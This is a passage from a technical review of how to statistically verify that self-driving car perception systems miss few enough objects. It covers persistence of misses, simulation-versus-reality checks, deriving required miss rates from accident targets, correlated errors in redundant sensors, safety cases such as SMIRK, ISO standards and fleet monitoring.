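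The tester can learn more about persistence by labelling a few more frames from the original recordings than from any number of extra simulation runs. Labelling the two frames after each of the 50 misses takes 100 labels. If the detector also misses the pedestrian in both following frames in 12 of the 50 cases, the estimated probability of three misses in a row is 5% × 24%, or 1.2%. Allowing for chance in the 12 cases gives a range of about 0.7% to 1.9%.

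An error model can include persistence by letting each detection depend on earlier ones. *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (2021) makes the detection rate depend on the last three outcomes and the distance to the obstacle, in 10-metre steps. Over 200 metres, this requires up to 160 rates. The team estimated them from 180,500 simulated images, but 1,000 labels would provide only about six per rate.

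### Carrying the uncertainty through to the crash rate

Simulating with a range of detection rates, instead of a single rate, accounts for uncertainty in the estimate. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, divide the distance to an obstacle into bins and calculate an exact binomial interval for the detection rate in each. They apply a Bonferroni correction across the bins, then widen each interval because the detection rate can vary within a bin. A program then finds the lowest and highest crash probabilities over all combinations of rates that the intervals allow.

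Narrow bins describe the detector in more detail, but each contains fewer labels. Suppose 1,000 labels are split equally into five bins, and one bin has 10 misses in 200. The 95% interval for that bin's miss rate runs from 2.4% to 9%. The upper estimate for the probability of three independent misses in a row in that bin is therefore about fifty times the lower one, compared with five times for the whole sample.

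Cleaveland and colleagues tested their method in CARLA with a braking system based on the detector YOLO11. They fitted the error model to 181,000 images from 500 simulated approaches, then ran 500 separate emergency stops. The car crashed in 330 of them, a rate of 66% (95% interval 62–70%). The full method's range included the true value at every bin width, though the range was very broad when the bins were wide. Models that used only the measured detection rates produced ranges that missed the true value at every bin width.

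This is good evidence for reporting a range, but a crash rate of 66% is far from rare. The binomial intervals also treat images from the same approach as independent, which can make the intervals too narrow. Because both the error model and the crashes came from CARLA, the test does not show how well CARLA matches real roads.

### Checks against real driving

*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest match between simulation and reality. It compares 138 real drives through intersections and 75 around curves with simulations reconstructed from the recordings. Real and simulated values correlated above 0.9 for both the distance to the nearest vehicle and the deviation from the centre of the lane. Using the simulated values as a control variate, the same kind of correction as in prediction-powered inference, reduced the variance of the real-world estimates by 70–83%.

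These quantities have a value on every drive, whereas a crash almost never happens. The team also compared a simple simulation with a more elaborate one on how often a car came within a second of colliding. The correlation was about 0.43, which can reduce the variance by at most 18%. For a four-legged robot's errors in following speed commands, the correlation between simulation and reality was 0.07. Luo and colleagues note that their method estimates averages and may not capture rare dangers.

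*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) describes how a tester could directly compare failure rates in real and simulated drives. In its invented example, near misses occur in 17 of 500 real drives (3.4%) and 45 of 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The tester wants 95% confidence that the two rates differ by no more than two percentage points, but these results give only 83%. Unlimited simulated drives at the same rate would raise this only to 85%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 500 real drives.

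There is even less evidence on real misses. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), researchers drove a real car towards a stop sign partly hidden by a person, once at 10 mph and once at 25 mph. The detectors recognised the sign late or inconsistently, as they had in some CARLA runs. Two drives can show only that the same kind of failure occurs in simulation and in reality, though the paper takes them as confirmation that the simulated findings reflect real conditions. Several operators of automated vehicles have also reported missed detections on the road. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* points out that these reports don't account for how much the vehicles drove, so they can't provide a rate to compare with the simulated one.

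## From missed objects to a claim about the whole system

A labelled sample is used to estimate how often a vision system misses objects, but an authority that approves cars is concerned with accidents. Simulation can connect missed objects to accidents, though the result depends on how it models the vision system's errors. Safety engineers also use a simpler method, in which they divide the permitted accident rate among the steps that lead to an accident, then check each step with data suited to it.

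### From an accident rate to a miss rate

For one type of accident, the steps are

accidents per km = hazards met per km × chance that the system misses the hazard × chance that the miss matters × chance that the other safeguards fail

Dividing the permitted accident rate by the other three factors gives the permitted miss rate.

Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, work through a short version of this chain. Their car drives along a straight road at constant speed and has to stop for stationary objects. It may have at most one collision per 100,000 km. If road statistics show at most one object per 100 km, the car meets up to 1,000 objects in 100,000 km and may hit one of them. The detector may therefore fail to trigger the brakes for at most 0.1% of objects. The last two factors are 1 in this example, because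 every missed object leads to a collision and nothing else can stop the car.

If the limit on objects and the limit on misses each hold with 95% confidence, the limit on collisions holds with at least 90% confidence.

If the detector's true miss rate is half the limit, the test needs 19,439 labelled objects to give it an 80% chance of passing. This is the plan with 12 permitted failures from the earlier table on good detectors that fail the test. The test of the other factor, how often the objects occur, has the same chance of passing if they are counted over about 1,940 km of road and their true frequency is also half the limit (computed from the paper's figures). A direct road test would need at least 230,000 km without a collision to give the same 90% confidence.

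A car that meets one object every 200 km would have to drive 3.9 million km to meet the 19,439 objects required for the component test. The component test therefore takes much less work only if the tester can place objects on a test site or collect images of them in some other way. Vaicenavicius and colleagues suggest laboratory experiments. The tester then has to assume that the detector misses staged objects as often as real ones, and cannot confirm this from either of the two counts.

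The other two factors can relax the requirement considerably. If a driver would brake in time for 90% of the objects the system misses, the permitted miss rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, and the smallest possible test shrinks from 2,995 labelled objects to 299. But the 90% has to hold for these missed objects, which may be the dark or half-hidden ones that drivers also notice late, and drivers who trust the system may watch the road less closely.

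Vaicenavicius and colleagues present their car as a teaching example and do not claim it is realistic. For instance, it can brake when nothing is in its way without causing harm, whereas on a real road the car behind might hit it.

### From one approach to one image

The permitted 0.1% applies to a whole approach to an object, during which the camera takes several images. As in the simulations, the result depends on whether misses occur together. If the car gets three images in time to stop and needs only one detection, the detector can miss the object in 10% of images when misses are independent, but in only 0.1% when they always occur together.

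Vaicenavicius and colleagues use both extremes. A miss rate below 0.1% per image supports a claim that the car is safe, however the misses are related. A rate above 10% supports a claim that the car is unsafe, unless a miss in one image somehow makes a miss in the next less likely. Between the two, the tester can't tell from the per-image rate whether the car is safe, and has to label whole approaches.

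Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, derives a per-image limit for an aircraft system that warns pilots about "no entry" signs on the ground. The pilots are the main safeguard, so the safety assessment classifies a faulty warning as minor and permits one per 1,000 flight hours. Dividing this allowance among the possible causes and accounting for two signs per flight limits detector failures to one taxi operation in 5,000, or 0.02%.

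The detector examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign, and the system confirms the sign if at least six of them contain a detection. It therefore fails if the detector misses the sign in seven or more images. With independent misses at rate p, the chance of this is

Σ (from i = 7 to 12) C(12, i) p^i (1 − p)^(12 − i)

The binomial formula gives a failure rate of 0.02%, the limit, when the miss rate is about 12.4% per image. Pai sets the required miss rate at 10%, which gives a failure rate of 0.005%. In an earlier analysis of the system, Dmitriev and colleagues (2024) required only five detections and permitted a miss rate of 19%. The formula gives a failure rate of 0.04% for that design, twice the limit.

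Pai acknowledges that successive images of the same sign are not independent. If the detector misses each sign in either all 12 images or none, a miss rate of 10% per image means the system fails on 10% of approaches, 500 times the permitted rate. Pai argues that the independence assumption is acceptable for setting the requirement but not for verifying that the system meets it.

The 10% is therefore a design target. Using a cautious formula that holds for any distribution, Pai calculates that estimating the per-image miss rate to within 1.2 percentage points takes 26,393 independent images. But even a perfect estimate of that rate would not show that the system fails in at most 0.02% of taxi operations. Showing this directly, with 95% confidence, takes 14,978 independent approaches without a failure.

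### Counting only the objects that matter

The miss rate for all labelled pedestrians is the wrong number to use in the chain if most of them are in no danger. Suppose a sample contains 10,000 pedestrians, of whom 500 are within stopping distance and either in the car's path or about to enter it. The detector misses 800 pedestrians, including 10 of the 500. Its overall miss rate is 8%, but its miss rate for the 500 relevant pedestrians is 2%.

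The tester also has to define exposure the same way. If the miss rate covers only pedestrians in the car's path, the first factor in the chain must count only those pedestrians. The 2% now comes from 500 people instead of 10,000, so its 95% upper bound is about 3.4%.

*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) lists several measures that take relevance into account. Risk Ranked Recall (2021) calculates recall separately for objects at different levels of risk. A measure by Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2023) accounts for an object's distance, whether a collision is possible and how soon it would happen. Volk and colleagues (2020) combine the accuracy of the bounding box with the risk of a collision, its likely severity and the time the system takes to recognise the object.

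Recall figures for separate levels of risk fit directly into the chain, because one minus the recall at the highest level is a miss rate. A score that combines distance, severity and delay is not a probability, so a developer can use it to compare detectors but can't multiply it by the number of hazards per kilometre.

All these measures need a rule for deciding who is at risk. A pedestrian on the pavement may look irrelevant in one frame and step into the road in the next. A rule based only on current position would leave out that pedestrian, so a cautious tester would count anyone who could reach the car's path before the car can stop.

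### Two sensors instead of one

Redundancy, the use of several systems to do the same job, seems to make small samples more useful. If two sensors each miss 1% of pedestrians and their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian only 0.01% of the time. Showing a 1% miss rate takes hundreds of labels, rather than the tens of thousands needed to show a 0.01% rate directly.

If the misses have a correlation of ρ and each sensor has a miss rate of p, the joint miss rate is

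p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With p at 1% and a correlation of 0.1, the joint miss rate is 0.01% + 0.099%, or about 0.11%. Even this low correlation makes joint misses about eleven times as common as they would be if the misses were independent.

Suppose the car needs a joint miss rate of at most 0.02%. The table shows how many labelled pedestrians the tester needs. It assumes that both sensors record the same pedestrians, that neither misses any, and that the tester knows the correlation. The 95% confidence level applies to both sensors together.

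| Correlation | Each sensor may miss | Labelled pedestrians needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41% | 259 |
| 0.01 | 1.00% | 366 |
| 0.1 | 0.20% | 1,876 |
| 0.5 | 0.04% | 9,225 |
| Unknown, so the tester counts joint misses | – | 14,978 |

In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) make the same calculation for deaths on German roads. They start from one death per 250 million km, require automated cars to be ten times safer and allow perception errors to account for half of the remaining risk. With one test frame every 10 metres, showing this with 95% confidence takes 1.5 trillion frames. At five minutes per frame and the 2019 minimum wage, labelling them would cost €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output that year.

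Two independent subsystems would cut this to 52.2 million frames in total, which a large company could conceivably label. But with a correlation of only 0.01, the number rises to 36.9 billion.

Gottschalk and colleagues measured far higher correlations. When pairs of networks classified handwritten letters, their errors had a correlation of 0.71 if they shared training data and 0.58 if they didn't. Giving the two networks different designs hardly changed the correlation. Special training that discouraged shared errors brought it below 0.3 but reduced accuracy from 91% to 72%. The lowest correlations, averaging about 0.25, came from networks that saw three-dimensional digits from different angles, which imitated different sensors. Special training lowered that average to 0.15 but badly damaged accuracy. The team concluded that redundancy could reduce the amount of test data needed by a factor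 of ten at most.

These networks were wrong on roughly a tenth to a third of images, so the figures may not apply to rare misses. Among the images on which a pair of networks was most confident, the correlation between their errors was close to 1, so when one was wrong, the other almost always was too. This suggests that networks could share rare misses even more often than the overall figures imply. However, some of these shared errors may have been wrong labels, since two good networks would both give the right answer and both be marked wrong.

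Misses by a camera and a radar may be less correlated, since darkness affects only the camera, but a manufacturer would have to prove this. Gottschalk and colleagues show that proving a low enough correlation takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. This is because the correlation depends on how often both sensors miss the same object, which is the rare event the tester wanted to avoid counting.

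### Measuring groups of detectors

Nagao and Machida propose two measures for groups of detectors that don't depend on how the car combines the results. For each image, they list every real object and every false alarm. Coverage is the share of this list that at least one detector gets right, and certainty is the share that every detector gets right. Both are averaged over all images. If two detectors both find a person, only one finds a bicycle, and neither finds a dog, coverage is 2/3 and certainty is 1/3. Older versions of these measures counted whole images and would give zero for both.

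They tested the measures in CARLA.

| Detectors | Coverage | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| 2 | 90.4% | 72.5% |
| 3 | 93.2% | 70.0% |
| 5 | 95.6% | 62.8% |

With two detectors, both were wrong on 9.6% of the list and at least one was wrong on 27.5%, so their separate error rates add up to about 37%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong on at most about 3.4% of the list (18.5% squared). The actual figure is nearly three times that, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.4. Detectors with different designs covered each other's errors better than closely related ones. The best pair had 92.9% coverage, while pairs from the YOLO family had only about 85%.

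Coverage is the best result that any way of combining the detectors could achieve. The car could reach it only by choosing the right detector each time. If it accepts every detection, it misses fewer objects but also accepts all the false alarms. Coverage also gives a missed pedestrian the same weight as a false alarm. It is useful for choosing which detectors to combine, but a safety argument requires the joint miss rate for relevant objects. All the results come from one simulated town, and an error rate of several per cent is far too high to count as rare.

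### A safety argument for stop signs

A safety case, also called an assurance case, is a structured argument that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each step. In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) build the numerical part of a safety case for a program that recognises stop signs in Germany. They take as given that the program may miss a stop sign without warning in at most 0.2% of images, and they want to show with 99.99% confidence that it meets this limit.

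The imagined test set contains 100,000 images of stop signs. A program exactly at the limit would miss about 200 of them. To conclude with the required confidence that a program is within the limit, the tester must find fewer than 149 misses. This calculation assumes that the images represent German roads, that the labels are right and that nobody uses the program elsewhere.

Kläs and colleagues then drop some of these assumptions and allow for images from outside the intended conditions, for example because Germany has redesigned its signs or the car has crossed into France. No test set can represent all such images, so they assume that the program always fails on them. They put the share of these images at 0.05%, which uses up a quarter of the permitted failure rate.

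Two safeguards partly offset this. The first is a monitor that flags doubtful results while the car is driving. In the example, it catches 85 of about 200 failures, which supports a claim that it catches at least 30%. The second is a GPS check that detects when the car has left Germany. But if 0.1% of the labels are wrong and each one could hide a miss, the tester has to subtract 0.1 percentage points from the permitted rate.

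Each row of the table includes the factors in the rows above it. Each figure is the highest upper bound on the program's failure rate that the test may give.

| Factor added | Labels all correct | 0.1% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Test result alone | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| Use outside the intended conditions | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Monitor that flags doubtful results | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| GPS check | 0.25% | 0.15% |

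If wrong labels are the only complication, the tester is allowed to find fewer than 64 misses instead of 149. If the system is also used outside its intended conditions, with no safeguards, the limit is only about 25 (computed from the binomial distribution).

No test result supports the 0.05% figure. Kläs and colleagues base it on records of where cars have driven, how often signs have changed, and expert judgement, and they say that statistics alone usually can't provide this number. The argument depends heavily on it, because if the true share were 0.2%, or one image in 500, it would use up the entire permitted rate. Without the GPS check, even a program that never missed a German stop sign would then fail to meet the target.

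Kläs and colleagues make a similar judgement about the GPS check. They assume that foreign roads account for half of the images outside the intended conditions and that the check catches 99% of these foreign-road images. They leave more advanced methods for detecting unfamiliar images out of the calculation, because nobody has a representative sample of everything unfamiliar on which to measure them, but still recommend them as a last line of defence. Both choices seem right, because the benefit of these methods is plausible but unmeasured.

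### SMIRK: a complete case in a simulator

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published a full safety case for SMIRK, an open-source system that brakes automatically for pedestrians. SMIRK uses a YOLO detector and runs in a simulator. The team followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe. AMLAS has six stages:

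1. Define the component's role in the whole system.
2. Set its safety requirements.
3. Collect data that match the requirements.
4. Train the model.
5. Test it on data that had no influence on training.
6. Install it in the system and test the whole.

The process produces 34 pieces of evidence. The team found that even very narrow operating conditions led to a large safety case. The last stage matters because many dangerous errors don't show up when a tester checks the detector on single images. In SMIRK, the tester can see whether the simulated car brakes.

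The weak step is inferring how SMIRK would perform on a real road from how it performs in the simulator. More simulated images can narrow the uncertainty about its performance in the simulator, but they cannot show that it would recognise real pedestrians equally well. Borg and colleagues report that the simulator particularly limits the value of images without pedestrians. A simulated street contains only the objects that somebody has modelled, so it is poorly suited to finding out what a detector mistakes for a person.

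This doesn't undermine the case as a demonstration, since SMIRK operates only in the simulator. A carmaker that used the same argument for a real car would have to add a comparison with real images, and the number of real images would limit how strong the claim could be.

### What standards require of test data

ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise even when nothing in the car has broken, such as a camera system failing to recognise a pedestrian in low sun. It was still a draft when Borg and colleagues described it, and ISO published it in 2022. The standard separates known dangerous scenarios from unknown ones. Developers must verify that the system copes with the known scenarios, then look for unknown ones and estimate how likely the car is to meet those that remain. If the remaining risk is too high, they must change the system and repeat the process.

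Slices and quotas suit the known scenarios, and random samples of ordinary driving suit the unknown ones. Vaicenavicius and colleagues describe the acceptance criterion under the standard as an upper limit on expected harm, and their chain of reasoning starts from that limit. Borg and colleagues point out, however, that each company has to decide how to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient. A company can follow the process whether it tests 1,000 images or 100,000.

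ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, including the data for training and testing it. AMLAS also calls for data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and for developers to justify and document any shortcomings. Kläs and colleagues object that documenting a shortcoming doesn't show how much it affects the failure rate. In their example, a note that 0.1% of labels are wrong would look harmless, although those labels use up half of the permitted failure rate.

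Laws can leave the same gap. In 2021, Gottschalk and colleagues criticised new German legislation on experimental automated driving because it covered the sensing equipment but set no minimum performance for the AI that interprets the sensor data.

### Monitoring cars in use

After release, a fleet covers more distance than any test can. A thousand cars that each drive 50 km a day cover 300,000 km in six days. If none of them hits a stationary object in that time, this supports the limit of one collision per 100,000 km with 95% confidence. Fleet driving also tests the whole chain at once, including how often such objects appear and whether drivers step in.

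Testing for rarer harms takes much longer. To show a rate below one death per 250 million km, the same fleet would have to drive about 750 million km without a death, which would take 41 years. A fleet of 100,000 cars would need five months, but the public would already have borne the risk by then. Gottschalk and colleagues warn against using the difficulty of testing as an excuse to release cars first and judge the risk afterwards.

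Most misses don't cause a collision, so a fleet can have thousands of them without anyone noticing. Engineers can find some by having cars save images whenever a driver brakes for something the system didn't report, or when a pedestrian first appears in the system's output at very short range. Like the results of any search, these images help engineers fix the system but can't show how often misses occur.

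To estimate the miss rate, the manufacturer can have cars send in frames chosen at random and pay people to label them. These frames come from the roads, weather and seasons customers drive in, which the original pool may not have represented. The manufacturer can also use the fleet to check the assumptions behind a safety case. For the stop-sign program, location records would show how often cars leave Germany, and a sample of recent images would show whether signs have changed. Kläs and colleagues expect the share of images outside the intended conditions to grow over time, so an estimate from the year of release gradually becomes too optimistic.

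Software updates limit how much evidence a fleet can collect, because kilometres driven with an old version don't count directly towards a new one. With monthly updates, the fleet of 1,000 cars covers 1.5 million km per version. Driving that far without a collision is enough to show a collision rate below one per 500,000 km, but it provides almost no evidence about the death rate.
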